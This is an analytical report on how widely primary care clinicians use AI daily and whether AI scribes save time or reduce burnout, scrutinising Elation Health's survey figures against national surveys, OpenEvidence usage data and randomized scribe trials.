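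In September 2024, Elation Health reported that 66% of 100 clinicians believed AI had already significantly decreased their administrative burden. If they were all describing tools they used themselves, at least 66% of that sample used AI. Seventeen months later, Elation found that about the same share of 280 clinicians used it. Use is unlikely to have stayed flat for that long, so the two samples were probably different, or some of the 66 clinicians were giving an opinion of AI in general. Either way, it is risky to infer a trend from Elation's surveys.

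### Where does the 45% come from?

Elation Health's *Elation Survey Finds Nearly 40% of Primary Care Physicians Use AI-powered Tools* reported the 39.3% figure but didn't mention 45% or give dates for the survey. This was probably the May 2025 survey, published two months later, but it could have been a separate one.

If it is the same one, the two figures might cover different uses of AI. The announcement described the 39.3% as daily use "specifically for clinical documentation". Of the 291 clinicians, 39.3% would be about 114 and 45% would be about 131. The other 17 might have used AI every day for something else, such as looking up drug interactions.

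However, Elation wasn't consistent about what the 39.3% covered. It wrote on its blog that these clinicians used AI daily, "particularly" for documentation, and Medical Economics' *Nearly 40% of primary care physicians use AI for daily clinical documentation* (2025) uses "primarily". On that reading, the 39.3% already includes people who use AI daily for other things, and the extra 17 are unexplained. Pennic's caveat also weakens this explanation, because if the 45% already covered every use of AI, the 2026 survey would have had few categories left to add.

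It seems unlikely that the figures instead have different bases, with 39.3% being the share of all respondents who used AI daily and 45% the share of AI users who did. That would require 87% of respondents to have used AI (39.3 ÷ 45). Early in 2026, only a little over 65% of Elation's respondents used it, so use would have had to fall by about 20 points just as the company was adding AI features to its software.

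No whole number of respondents out of 291 gives 39.3%, but 114 out of 290 does, so one person may have skipped the question. Neither Pennic nor the 2025 announcement explains how the 39.3% and the 45% are related.

### How big was the rise?

Taken at face value, the rise is 30 percentage points. Both surveys have a margin of error, and the margin for the difference between them combines the two:

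margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share and the base in 2025, and p₂ and n₂ are the same for 2026. Assuming that the 45% is a share of all 291 respondents:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 291 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 120) = 0.096

The rise is 30 points, give or take about 10. That margin is calculated as if the volunteers were a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

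The rise from 45% to 75% compares all respondents in 2025 with only AI users in 2026. Comparing all respondents in both years requires replacing the 75% with one of the lower estimates from the previous section.

| 2026 figure | Rise from 45% | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (AI-using clinicians) | 30 points | ± 10 |
| 67% (estimated finishers) | 22 points | ± 10 |
| 55% (all responding clinicians, the floor) | 10 points | ± 10 |

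In the last row, the rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points. Starting from 39.3% instead of 45% would make the rise in every row about six points larger.

In the early 2026 survey, about 65% of respondents used AI. Suppose 45% of all respondents used AI daily in May 2025. Unless AI use fell after that, at most about 65% used AI at all that May, so at least 69% of AI users (45 ÷ 65) were already daily users, compared with 75% in the fall of 2026. Daily use among AI users would have risen by at most six points, and most of the growth would have come from clinicians who started using AI. This estimate is rough because it combines three different samples.

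More clinicians seem to have started using AI. By Elation's figures, the share using it at all rose from just over 65% early in 2026 to at least 74% that fall (120 of 163). The increase is about nine points and the margin of error is nearly as large, but both figures count non-users in the base. Excluding people who dropped out of the fall survey, the share is closer to 90% and the increase is about 25 points.

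By contrast, the broader question in 2026 could have raised the figure for daily use even if nobody changed what they did. A clinician who asked a chatbot about doses every morning in both years might have counted as a daily user only in 2026. Pennic doesn't list the categories that Elation added, so nobody can subtract their effect from the 75%.

To compare the two years fairly, Elation would have to ask the same question about the same kinds of AI in both years, invite people in the same way, and count those who answer "never". It could do part of this with existing data by publishing the 2026 share for only the categories it asked about in 2025. The American Medical Association has a series of this sort. It surveyed physicians in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the average number of purposes for which they used AI rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026.

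Even then, Elation's customers in the two years would not be the same people. The company reported 36,000 clinicians in July 2025 and more than 50,000 clinical users by the following April. If "clinicians" and "clinical users" mean the same thing, more than a quarter of the current users joined in between, and some may have chosen Elation because it was advertising itself as an AI platform. Daily use among its customers could therefore rise even if none of the older customers changed their habits. Surveying the same clinicians each time would separate changes in habits from changes in who the customers are.

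### Evidence of growth outside the surveys

There is good reason to expect a real increase after May 2025, because Elation Health launched a set of AI features inside its record system that August at no additional cost. Price had been an obstacle for some small practices. In Medical Economics' *80% of independent PCPs are worried about money* (2026), Melissa Lucarelli, a family physician in rural Wisconsin, describes deciding against a scribe that would have cost her three-clinician practice about $1,500 a month. She expected record companies to include AI in their normal prices eventually, which is roughly what Elation did in August.

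Clinicians seem to have adopted the new features quickly. In September 2025, Elation Health reported that adoption had more than doubled among active clinicians since the launch. Anthropic's *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude* later reported that adoption of AI tools across the platform had more than tripled. These figures presumably come from usage logs, so they don't depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire.

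The growth figures also have no starting level. A threefold increase could take adoption from 5% of clinicians to 15%, or from 25% to 75%. Early growth is bound to look fast when the first count comes from the weeks after a launch, and "adoption" could mean opening a feature once. Elation also mentioned that in some practices every active clinician was using AI each week, but those could be practices with only one doctor.

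Doctors elsewhere have also been using AI more. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share using it to summarize research and standards of care rose by 26 percentage points between 2024 and early 2026. A large increase within a year or two is clearly possible, and it would be surprising if use had not also risen among Elation's clinicians.

### Why do fewer clinicians report less stress and more joy?

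Reported benefits have mostly gone down while reported use has gone up.

| Survey | Who answered | Less stress or burnout | More joy in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Note Assist testers, number undisclosed | 87% | 75% |
| "Select surveys" up to November 2025 | Clinicians, number undisclosed | – | 67% |
| November 2025 | 69 physicians | 61% | – |
| January–February 2026 | AI users among 280 clinicians | 35% | – |
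| September–October 2026 | 120 AI-using clinicians | 48% | 29% |

Comparisons with the 87% figure are especially rough because Elation Health reported one number for clinicians who provided better care and experienced less burnout.

Chance could explain the drop from 61% to 48%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Primary care doctors say AI saves time*, 69 physicians answered the November 2025 survey, so the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The fall in joy from 67% to 29% is much too large to be chance, unless fewer than about ten people answered the earlier surveys. But Elation selected the surveys behind the 67%, and if it selected them because their results were good, an ordinary survey would probably show a lower figure.

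The fall 2026 figure of 64% makes time savings look steady only when compared with the November 2025 figure, which counted "significant" savings. Elation Health also reported that 80% of clinicians had saved time across its 2024 and 2025 surveys. That figure is probably the better comparison because, like the 64%, it was reported without the word "significant". It implies a drop of 16 points.

Differences in wording may explain much of this. The winter 2026 survey asked about AI tools in general, while the November 2025 and fall 2026 results concern Elation's platform. The question format also matters. A clinician asked "Has AI reduced your stress?" may well agree, but might not tick "less stress" on a list where "saves time" already seems to cover it. Pennic doesn't reproduce the 2026 question.

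Fading novelty is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the sequence of results very well. Some people probably do get used to the benefit. A doctor who used to chart until nine at night would notice the difference in her first month with a scribe, and two years later might think of her free evenings as normal. But the share reporting less burnout fell from 61% to 35% in about three months and then rose to 48% by the fall, and fading novelty would not produce that rise, at least without many new users. Movements that large in both directions look more like differences between the surveys than changes in how clinicians feel.

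The mix of respondents has changed. Those in August 2024 had agreed to test a new product. Elation Health's *Clinician Survey* covered users of one feature, Note Assist with Actions, and 70% of them felt more focused and engaged during visits, compared with 46% of clinicians in the fall of 2026. The latest group includes anyone who uses AI, and someone who occasionally opens a free chart summary has less to gain than someone who went looking for a scribe. If Elation's tools have spread from enthusiasts to everyone else, the average benefit could fall even if no individual clinician benefits less. One result points the other way, with 42% noting a reduced cognitive burden in the latest survey, compared with "more than one-third" of the Actions users.

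I'd be wrong to treat early adopters as always the happiest, though.

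## Do other surveys and usage records show the same level of use?

Other surveys suggest that about half of American physicians use AI at work every day, with a higher share in family medicine. Elation's results are consistent with this when the percentages cover the same group, either AI users or all physicians. The closest comparison is a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that includes over 85% of US physicians and offers its own AI tools. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 74% of the AI users it surveyed used AI daily, nearly the same as Elation's 75%, which is also a share of AI users. Among all physicians in the Doximity survey, including those who didn't use AI, about 47% used it daily.

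### What the surveys counted

Most other surveys asked a slightly different question. Doximity published two more results in 2026. The first, in August, combined daily and weekly use (Hughes, 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*). The second, which Vaidya covered in November, was about daily use. In fall 2024, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) ran a primary care survey with Rock Health, which advises companies on health technology. *Survey* (Waldren, 2025) summarizes the results, and Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor's Bag* adds detail.

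| Sponsor | Date | Sample | What the figure counts | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAFP and Rock Health | September–November 2024 | 1,267 US primary care clinicians | Ever used AI at work | All | 50% |
| Blease and colleagues | August 2025 | 1,003 British GPs | Currently use an AI scribe | All | 14% |
| Doximity | November 2025–January 2026 | US physicians in 15 specialties | Currently use AI in practice | All | 63% |
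| American Medical Association | January–February 2026 | 1,692 US physicians | Use AI for at least one of 17 purposes | The 1,342 who answered | 72% |
| Heidi | May 2026 | 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries | Use AI daily or several times a week | All | 86% |
| Doximity | Published August 2026 | US physicians | Use AI daily or weekly | All | 66% |
| Doximity | Published November 2026 | US physicians | Use AI daily | All | More than half |
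| Elation | September–October 2026 | 163 US primary care clinicians | Use AI daily | The 120 in the AI-using group | 75% |

Among the 2026 surveys, only the American Medical Association's has a sponsor that doesn't offer AI tools to clinicians. The association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts professional use at over 80%, but this widely known figure is too high for this comparison. The full report gives 81% for "any awareness or use", which combines the 72% who named at least one purpose they use AI for with another 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. Some of that 9% may well use AI without realizing it, but they didn't report using it.

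The American Medical Association also didn't ask how often physicians use AI at work. It asked about frequency only for personal use, and 35% used AI every day outside work. That question counted customer service chatbots and AI-assisted internet search, so reading the AI summary above search results could presumably count as use. In the 2024 primary care survey, 18% used AI daily outside work. Some of the difference may be growth, and some may come from the American Medical Association's broad definition.

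Heidi's 86% is the highest figure in the table and the hardest to interpret. It includes people who use AI several times a week, so the daily share is lower by an unknown amount. Only 57% of respondents considered AI a routine part of practice, so at least 29% used it several times a week or more without considering it routine. Heidi also doesn't explain in its announcement how it found its respondents. If it recruited mainly from its own customers, the result may have little to do with clinicians in general. In Blease and colleagues' survey of British GPs, for example, only 14% used any scribe, and 86% of those who did used Heidi's.

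### One group of physicians, four percentages

In Doximity's winter survey, the rate of weekly AI use depends heavily on whether it is measured among AI users or all physicians. EMARKETER's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* reports that 98% of the AI users surveyed used AI at least once a week. Since 63% of physicians in the survey used AI at all, that is about 62% of all those surveyed.

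| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI users who use it daily | – | 74% |
| Physicians who currently use AI | – | 63% |
| Physicians who use AI at least weekly | 63% × 98% | 62% |
| Physicians who use AI daily | 63% × 74% | 47% |

All four percentages describe the same doctors in the same few weeks. Almost as many physicians used AI weekly as used it at all, so few had only tried it once or twice. The share using it daily was about 15 points lower than the share using it weekly. Doximity also advertised a figure of 94%, which includes physicians who don't use AI but would like to.

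The share of physicians who used AI at all rose from 47% in early 2025 to 63% by early 2026, while the share who used it daily rose from about 30% to about 47%. *Doximity Releases 2026 Report on Physician AI Adoption Across 15 Medical Specialties* (Pennic, 2026) mislabels the first pair of figures as "daily usage".

The 2024 survey has a similar spread. Half of the primary care clinicians had used AI for at least one purpose at work, and 32% had used it for clerical tasks such as drafting messages or notes. According to Waldren, about half of that 32% did so daily, or about 16% of everyone surveyed. The share who used AI daily for any purpose was probably higher, because 24% had used it to manage information and 23% for help with clinical decisions, but it could not have been more than 50%. If Elation's estimate of somewhere between 50% and 70% is right for primary care in general, daily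 use has grown a great deal in two years.

### Family medicine

Doximity is the only one of these sponsors to publish a daily figure for a primary care specialty. In its two surveys combined, 58% of family physicians used AI, and 88% of those users used it every day, including half who used it several times a day. That gives

58% × 88% = 51%

of all family physicians, compared with 37% of physicians in every specialty. Family physicians were no more likely than cardiologists to use AI, but the ones who did used it unusually often. Family medicine involves a lot of notes and a wide range of conditions, so scribes and search assistants both have plenty to do.

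The 51% is also somewhat out of date, because it combines two surveys, the first of which took place in March and April 2025. Across all specialties, daily use was about nine points higher in the second survey than in the two combined. If family medicine followed the same pattern, about 60% of family physicians were using AI daily by January 2026.

Elation's AI users seem to use AI slightly less often than Doximity's family physicians: 75% use it daily, compared with 88%. This may be because more of Elation's clinicians use AI. At least 74% of those who answered in the fall were AI users, and a group that large probably includes people who only open a chart summary now and then. The two surveys are also most of a year apart, and Doximity cautions that its sample may not represent all physicians.

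### Records from an AI search tool

Usage logs avoid the problems of volunteer surveys. The largest study of such logs, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, appeared in JAMA on October 15, 2026, and examined OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, who had asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, the tool's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

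The researchers used a large language model to sort the questions by purpose and topic. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, while only 13.9% were about diagnosis. According to Nonalgorithmic, 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions were about fields other than their own, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. A reference tool suits these questions, and a family physician with a patient on an unfamiliar kidney drug might have several in a week.

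The study is good evidence that a very large number of clinicians use AI, but a monthly count can't show how many use it daily, because a person normally counts as a monthly user after asking a single question. The article *OpenEvidence* (2026), written for Swiss doctors, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next and concludes that the platform has become a daily working tool. That conclusion doesn't follow, since someone who asks one question a month would be among the 90%.

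The number of consultations gives only a rough idea of how many physicians use a tool daily. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) repeats company figures from an NBC News story, which reported that about 650,000 physicians were using OpenEvidence and held nearly 27 million consultations with it in April 2026. That is an average of 42 each, or about two per working day. If every physician were close to the average, nearly all of them would be daily users. But if a fifth of them held eight consultations every working day, the other four-fifths would need only about eight a month to reach the same total, and the share of daily users could be as low as 20%.

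The company's count of 650,000 physicians active in one month also looks too high. The JAMA study found only 556,200 over the entire two and a half years, so the company's count can't be right unless the study missed many physicians. The 650,000 probably included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

According to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the company makes a bolder claim, that over 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000, consult the tool daily. This claim has the same problem. The 400,000 would be 72% of all the physicians in the JAMA study, including any who asked one question in 2024 and never used the tool again. That isn't impossible, but confirming it would require daily counts. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, so the company presumably has those counts.

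If 400,000 is 40% of US physicians, there are about a million, and the 556,200 in the study are about 56% of them. Daily use of OpenEvidence must be well below that. A survey covering any AI use can still find a higher figure, because it also includes physicians who use a scribe or a general chatbot.

### How often clinicians switch on a scribe

Fewer than a third of American physicians use an AI scribe. Doximity's winter survey found that 29% did, up from 20% the previous spring, and the American Medical Association found that 28% used AI to document visits or billing codes. Since about 47% of the physicians Doximity surveyed used AI daily, at least 18% must have used it daily for something other than a scribe. Literature search was the most common use, at 35%.

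Scribe logs record the visits in which the software was running, so they can show how often clinicians use it as well as whether they do. Cleveland Clinic's figures are among the highest. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,826 of 6,130 eligible clinicians (79%) had used the scribe at least once. After a year, those who had used it at least 50 times were using it in 70% of eligible visits. If these frequent users saw about as many patients as their colleagues, the scribe was running in at most 55% of all eligible visits (79% × 70%), because the other clinicians used it rarely or never.

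Some of the paper's authors work for Ambience Healthcare, which makes the scribe, but the paper also reports lower results from elsewhere. It cites published adoption rates of 20% to 42% and a study in which the typical clinician used a scribe in 52.5% of visits. The middle half of clinicians in that study used one in 18% to 81% of visits.

Other logs show lighter use. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers 11.6 million visits between September 2024 and December 2025, and clinicians used the scribe in 20% of them. The monthly share, which includes visits to clinicians who never adopted the tool, rose from 3% to about 31% over that period. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, half of the 329 clinicians used the scribe, but it produced only about 8% of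 the notes. Use would probably be higher in primary care, because emergency departments are noisy and have many interruptions.

These percentages are much lower than the survey results but don't contradict them. A clinician who sees 18 patients a day and records 18% of her visits uses the scribe about three times a day. She would truthfully answer "every day" even though more than 80% of her notes involved no AI, and so would a clinician who used the scribe for only one visit a day.

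Averages can also hide people who use a scribe less than daily. *Beyond human ears* mentions a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. That averages about 357 visits per physician, or a little more than one per working day. Many presumably started partway through. But some must have used the scribe heavily while others went days without it, so we can infer very little from the total of 7,000 about how many used it daily.

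### Is 55% to 75% plausible for primary care nationally?

The lower half of that range is plausible, and 75% is probably too high. One way to estimate the national figure is to take the American Medical Association's 72% as the share of physicians who use AI, and multiply it by Doximity's share of users who use it daily:

72% × 74% = 53%

With the higher rate for family medicine, the result is

72% × 88% = 63%

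Both estimates are for early 2026. The separate estimate from Doximity's family physicians, about 60%, falls between them. Use has probably grown since then, but perhaps not very fast. The daily share among all physicians was about 47% in the winter, and Doximity said in November only that it was more than half. A reasonable guess for primary care physicians in the fall of 2026 is between 55% and 65%.

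About 85% of family physicians would have to use AI for 75% to use it daily, assuming that 88% of users still do so every day. Neither the American Medical Association nor Doximity has found use that widespread, even counting everyone who was unsure as a user. At the recent rate of growth, use could reach that level within a year or so.

These surveys' respondents were volunteers, like Elation's, so the surveys may all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. However, most of the national figures cover only physicians, while Elation also surveyed nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those two groups asked OpenEvidence the most questions per month, according to Nonalgorithmic, so including them might raise those figures.

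### Independent practices and health systems

At the start of 2026, Elation's customers used AI at about the national rate. Just over 65% of them used it in January and February, close to the 63% Doximity reported and a little below the American Medical Association's 72%. If their use is now well above the national level, most of the difference must have appeared since then.

National surveys don't help much in comparing small practices with large ones. The typical physician in the American Medical Association's survey worked in a practice with 26 physicians. Only 11% were in solo practice, and 23% owned all or part of their practice, so the survey's results mostly reflect what larger organizations provide.

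A health system can give thousands of clinicians access to AI and push them to use it. Cleveland Clinic required training before it granted access to the scribe, gave department heads dashboards that tracked their colleagues' progress, and had the vendor staff a support chat around the clock. A practice with three clinicians has nobody to do this. But clinicians in a large system may still not use the tool. About half of the Vanderbilt clinicians in a study by Wright and colleagues had not tried their scribe after more than two months.

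Owners of small practices have more freedom to choose. In the 2024 survey, 65% of primary care clinicians had little or no say in which AI their organization bought, according to Rock Health. An owner can start using a tool right away but also has to pay for it. British results suggest that small practices are slower to adopt scribes. About 5% of GPs in the smallest practices used one in August 2025, compared with about 15% of other GPs, based on figures from Blease and colleagues. Elation's customers avoid part of this problem because several AI features come with their record system, so their level of use may not reflect that of independent practices that use other software.

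Age might also reduce the use of search assistants in Elation's practices. Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence more, relative to their numbers, than any other group, and most clinicians in Elation's early 2026 survey had been practicing for more than ten years. The effect may be small in primary care, where early-career clinicians in the 2024 survey were no more likely than others to have tried AI.

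Search assistants and chatbots need no installation, and clinicians often start using AI without waiting for their employer. In Heidi's survey, 83% were using it without workplace guidance, a formal policy or a recommended tool. So the gap in use between small practices and health systems is probably wider for scribes than for AI in general. The three-clinician practice in Wisconsin that turned down a scribe at $1,500 a month could still have three daily AI users if each clinician looks up a drug interaction with a search assistant every morning.

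## Does AI save clinicians time and reduce burnout?

AI scribes save primary care clinicians time, probably 20 to 30 minutes in a full clinic day, and clinicians who get a scribe report less exhaustion. But Elation has advertised savings of about two hours a day, and no trial or large log study has found savings close to that.

Pennic reports that 64% of clinicians in the fall 2026 survey said AI saves them time, but doesn't say how much. In another Elation Health survey, from early 2026, 72% of AI users reported spending less time on documentation, again without a figure in minutes. The two-hour figure predates both surveys.

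### Two hours a day

In November 2025, Elation Health reported that clinicians using its AI saved an average of 12 minutes per visit, which often came to about two hours a day in a typical primary care schedule. Two hours is ten visits at 12 minutes each. A clinician who sees twenty patients would save twice as much:

20 × 12 minutes = 240 minutes, or four hours

The company's two figures are consistent if clinicians save the 12 minutes in only half of their visits, or if a typical schedule has ten visits. Elation doesn't say which it meant.

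Twelve minutes is also more than many clinicians spend on a note without an AI scribe. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared clinicians in a scribe pilot with others who had no scribe. Before the pilot, the median time in notes was 7.5 minutes per appointment in the pilot group and 9.2 in the comparison group. A quarter of the pilot group's values were above 13 minutes, so a slow writer could perhaps save 12 minutes, but that isn't believable as an average saving on notes alone.

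Elation's claim covers more than notes. In the same November survey, 44% of clinicians named medication reconciliation among the features that helped their efficiency most. But the pilot clinicians spent only about 22 minutes per appointment on all their EHR work, so saving 12 minutes would mean cutting that time by more than half.

Ashley Rogers, Elation's chief product officer, told Fierce Healthcare that the company's survey went further than studies of scribes alone because it included "quantified time savings". But clinicians estimated those savings themselves. To measure the time a tool saves, researchers need usage logs and a comparison group of clinicians who don't have the tool.

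### The randomized trials

Clinicians who ask for a scribe differ from those who don't. They may be more behind on their notes, or better with software. A randomized trial deals with this by randomly choosing who gets the scribe, or who gets it first.

The first two such trials came out in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which Paul Lukac led at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), assigned physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) presents the results of the other trial, at the University of Wisconsin. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. When a range includes zero, the scribe may have had no effect.

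| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties | 66 outpatient clinicians, 54 of them in family medicine, internal medicine or pediatrics |
| Tool | Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| Comparison | Physicians with no AI scribe | Clinicians still waiting for the scribe |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| How often clinicians used it | DAX in 33.5% of visits, Nabla in 29.5% | Median of 71% of notes |
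| Change in note time | Nabla: −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%); DAX: −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −20 minutes a day (−26 to −15) |
| Change in after-hours work | – | −11 minutes a day (−23 to 0) |

The UCLA percentages amount to very little time per note. According to HealthDay, physicians with Nabla cut their documentation time by an estimated 41 seconds, and those with no scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. The difference attributable to the scribe is 23 seconds, which would be less than eight minutes over twenty visits.

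That average includes visits in which physicians didn't use Nabla. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which they did, each of those visits saved about 78 seconds (23 ÷ 0.295), and a physician who used it for all twenty visits would save 26 minutes. This estimate is optimistic, because physicians presumably chose the visits in which a scribe would help most. More frequent use doesn't guarantee a saving either, since physicians used DAX slightly more often than Nabla and it barely changed their note time.

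In the direct comparison in the preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Nabla users came out 7.8% ahead of DAX users, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. The true difference could be close to zero, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Nabla works and DAX doesn't. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* also cautions that the trial covered one academic medical center for a short period.

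The Wisconsin trial's participants were more like Elation's customers, since most worked in primary care and they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All 66 eventually got the scribe, Abridge. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving it to everyone at once was impractical, so the researchers randomly divided them into three waves. While the first wave used Abridge, the later waves served as the comparison. The hospital system paid for the licenses, and the vendor contributed no money.

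Wisconsin's after-hours result depends on how the researchers treated extreme values. Converting everyone's hours to a standard eight-hour workday produced some implausible numbers. For example, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and charts for two would appear to chart for sixteen hours a day. Removing the most extreme 0.5% of the note-time data hardly changed the time saved on notes, but the reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the top 3% of the after-hours data.

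*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of this research, describes a third trial that also found less time spent on notes, as well as less burnout. The trial tested two scribes in a randomized crossover design, in which participants try each condition in turn.

These findings apply to particular versions of the software. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can update a scribe without notice, so clinicians in week 15 of a trial may be using a different tool than they had in week 2. UCLA ended its trial in January 2025, and today's scribes may well need less editing.

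### Notes, total EHR time and after-hours work

Note time is the time a clinician spends reading, writing and editing visit notes. Total EHR time also includes everything else done in the electronic health record, such as orders, test results, chart review and the inbox. After-hours time is the part of that total spent outside clinic hours.

Time spent on notes, total EHR time and after-hours work can change independently. Suppose an AI scribe saves a family physician 25 minutes of typing between appointments. Her note time falls. Her total EHR time also falls if she spends those minutes talking to patients, but not if she spends them answering patient messages. Either way, she may not finish work earlier, because the scribe doesn't reduce the refill requests she handles at eight in the evening.

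Researchers also define after-hours work differently. One study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) counts work done more than 30 minutes after the last appointment. A Massachusetts study of primary care practices, covered in I.M. Matters (2025), counts work between 5:30 p.m. and 7:00 a.m., plus weekends and holidays. A clinician whose last patient leaves at 3:30 p.m. and who charts until 5:00 p.m. has done an hour of after-hours work by the first definition and none by the second.

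The largest study to measure all three is by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, which JAMA published in April 2026. It used EHR logs from 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. At four of the five, eligible clinicians decided for themselves whether to sign up, so chance didn't create the two groups. The researchers instead compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

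effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

In primary care, adopters went from 3.02 hours of note time to 2.79, for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. Their colleagues without a scribe went from 2.79 to 2.98. That gives

(2.79 − 3.02) − (2.98 − 2.79) = −0.42 hours

or about 25 minutes less. After adjustment for the number of visits, the month and differences between individual clinicians, the estimate was 26.9 minutes. The table gives the adjusted results for primary care, all per eight scheduled hours.

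| Measure | Adopters, before the scribe | Change compared with non-adopters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note time | 3.0 hours | −26.9 minutes | −31.7 to −22.1 |
| Total EHR time | 8.7 hours | −25.0 minutes | −33.1 to −16.9 |
| After-hours EHR time | 3.7 hours | −3.4 minutes | −10.2 to +3.4 |

The 8.7 hours means that these clinicians spent more than an hour in the EHR for each hour of scheduled care. The reviewer at NEJM Clinician wrote "Yikes!" about this ratio.

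Primary care clinicians therefore saved about 25 minutes of EHR time, only about three of which came from after-hours work. Most of the rest must have come from the clinic day. The logs don't record what clinicians did with that time, but they may have given patients more attention. This evidence suggests that a scribe is more likely to satisfy the clinicians in Elation's survey who wanted more time with patients than those who wanted less after-hours work.

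Across all specialties, nurse practitioners and physician assistants with a scribe worked 19.7 fewer minutes after hours (5.4 to 34.0), while the difference for attending physicians, who have finished training, was essentially zero. Elation's survey combines these professions, although a nurse practitioner and a physician in the same practice could have good reason to answer differently.

Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved more, about 27 minutes of note time across all specialties. Lisa Rotenstein told TechTarget that "the more you use an AI scribe, the greater benefit you get". Clinicians who benefit more may also use the scribe more, since people tend to keep using a tool that works for them. In the paper, these heavier users make up 32% of adopters, but that base includes 452 clinicians whose level of use was unknown. Without them, the share is 43% (577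 of 1,357).

Spread over twenty visits, 26.9 minutes is about 1.3 minutes per visit, roughly a ninth of Elation's 12. Clinicians in independent practices may save more in a day than these academic clinicians, who had fewer visits. But to save two hours, they would still have to cut three hours of note time by two-thirds. In a study of simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe reduced documentation time by a similar proportion, 69.1%. The visits still didn't become significantly shorter, partly because clinicians had to review and edit the drafts.

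### Why a comparison group matters

The JAMA data also show how a simple before-and-after study can overstate a scribe's effect. Total EHR time fell by 0.73 hours, or 44 minutes, among primary care clinicians who adopted a scribe. Over the same period, it fell by 28 minutes among clinicians without one, for reasons unrelated to scribes. In a study of adopters alone, the full 44 minutes would have appeared to come from the scribe.

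Other studies show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which note time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. Subtracting the non-users' drop reduces the apparent saving from 30 seconds to 12. In the pilot with the 7.5-minute notes, note time per appointment fell by 0.5 minutes for users and 0.2 for the comparison group. Users' total EHR time fell by 2.0 minutes, compared with 0.4 in the comparison group, and after-hours documentation didn't differ.

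Using a comparison group can increase the estimated time saved by a scribe. In the JAMA study, time spent on notes rose among primary care clinicians without a scribe, so looking only at the adopters would have shown a saving of 14 minutes, about half the adjusted figure.

In one of the more favorable before-and-after results, the 84 pediatric clinicians in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* used a scribe for about 70% of their visits and saved 2.8 minutes of note time per appointment (2.1 to 3.5). They averaged 6.3 appointments per workday, so they saved about 18 minutes of note time a day. Their total EHR time fell by 14.8 minutes a day, which suggests they spent a few of the saved minutes elsewhere in the record.

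Comparing visits with and without an AI scribe is even riskier, because clinicians choose when to use it. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports an emergency department study in which physicians spent 28% less time on documentation when they used DAX Copilot. But they mostly used it for less serious cases and for patients who didn't need an interpreter, and those notes are probably quicker to write anyway.

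Whether an AI scribe saves time also depends on what it replaces. In a pilot covered by the same review, physicians seeing adult patients spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A practice that already employs a scribe could lose time by switching to AI, even if it saves money.

### Burnout

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging than the evidence on after-hours work, although it comes entirely from questionnaires. The UCLA researchers used three. One measures work exhaustion on a scale from 0 to 4, another measures how demanding the work feels from 0 to 400, and the Mini-Z covers stress, burnout and working conditions from 10 to 50, with higher scores being better. Compared with physicians who had no scribe, those with either scribe improved on all three:

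| Questionnaire | Change with either scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.27 | −0.48 to −0.07 |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −35.8 | −63.7 to −7.9 |
| Mini-Z (10 to 50) | +2.76 | +1.41 to +4.10 |

Each change is about 7% to 9% of its scale. These averages could reflect a slight improvement for nearly everyone or a large one for a few. These were secondary outcomes, and the researchers want larger trials at several centers to confirm the results.

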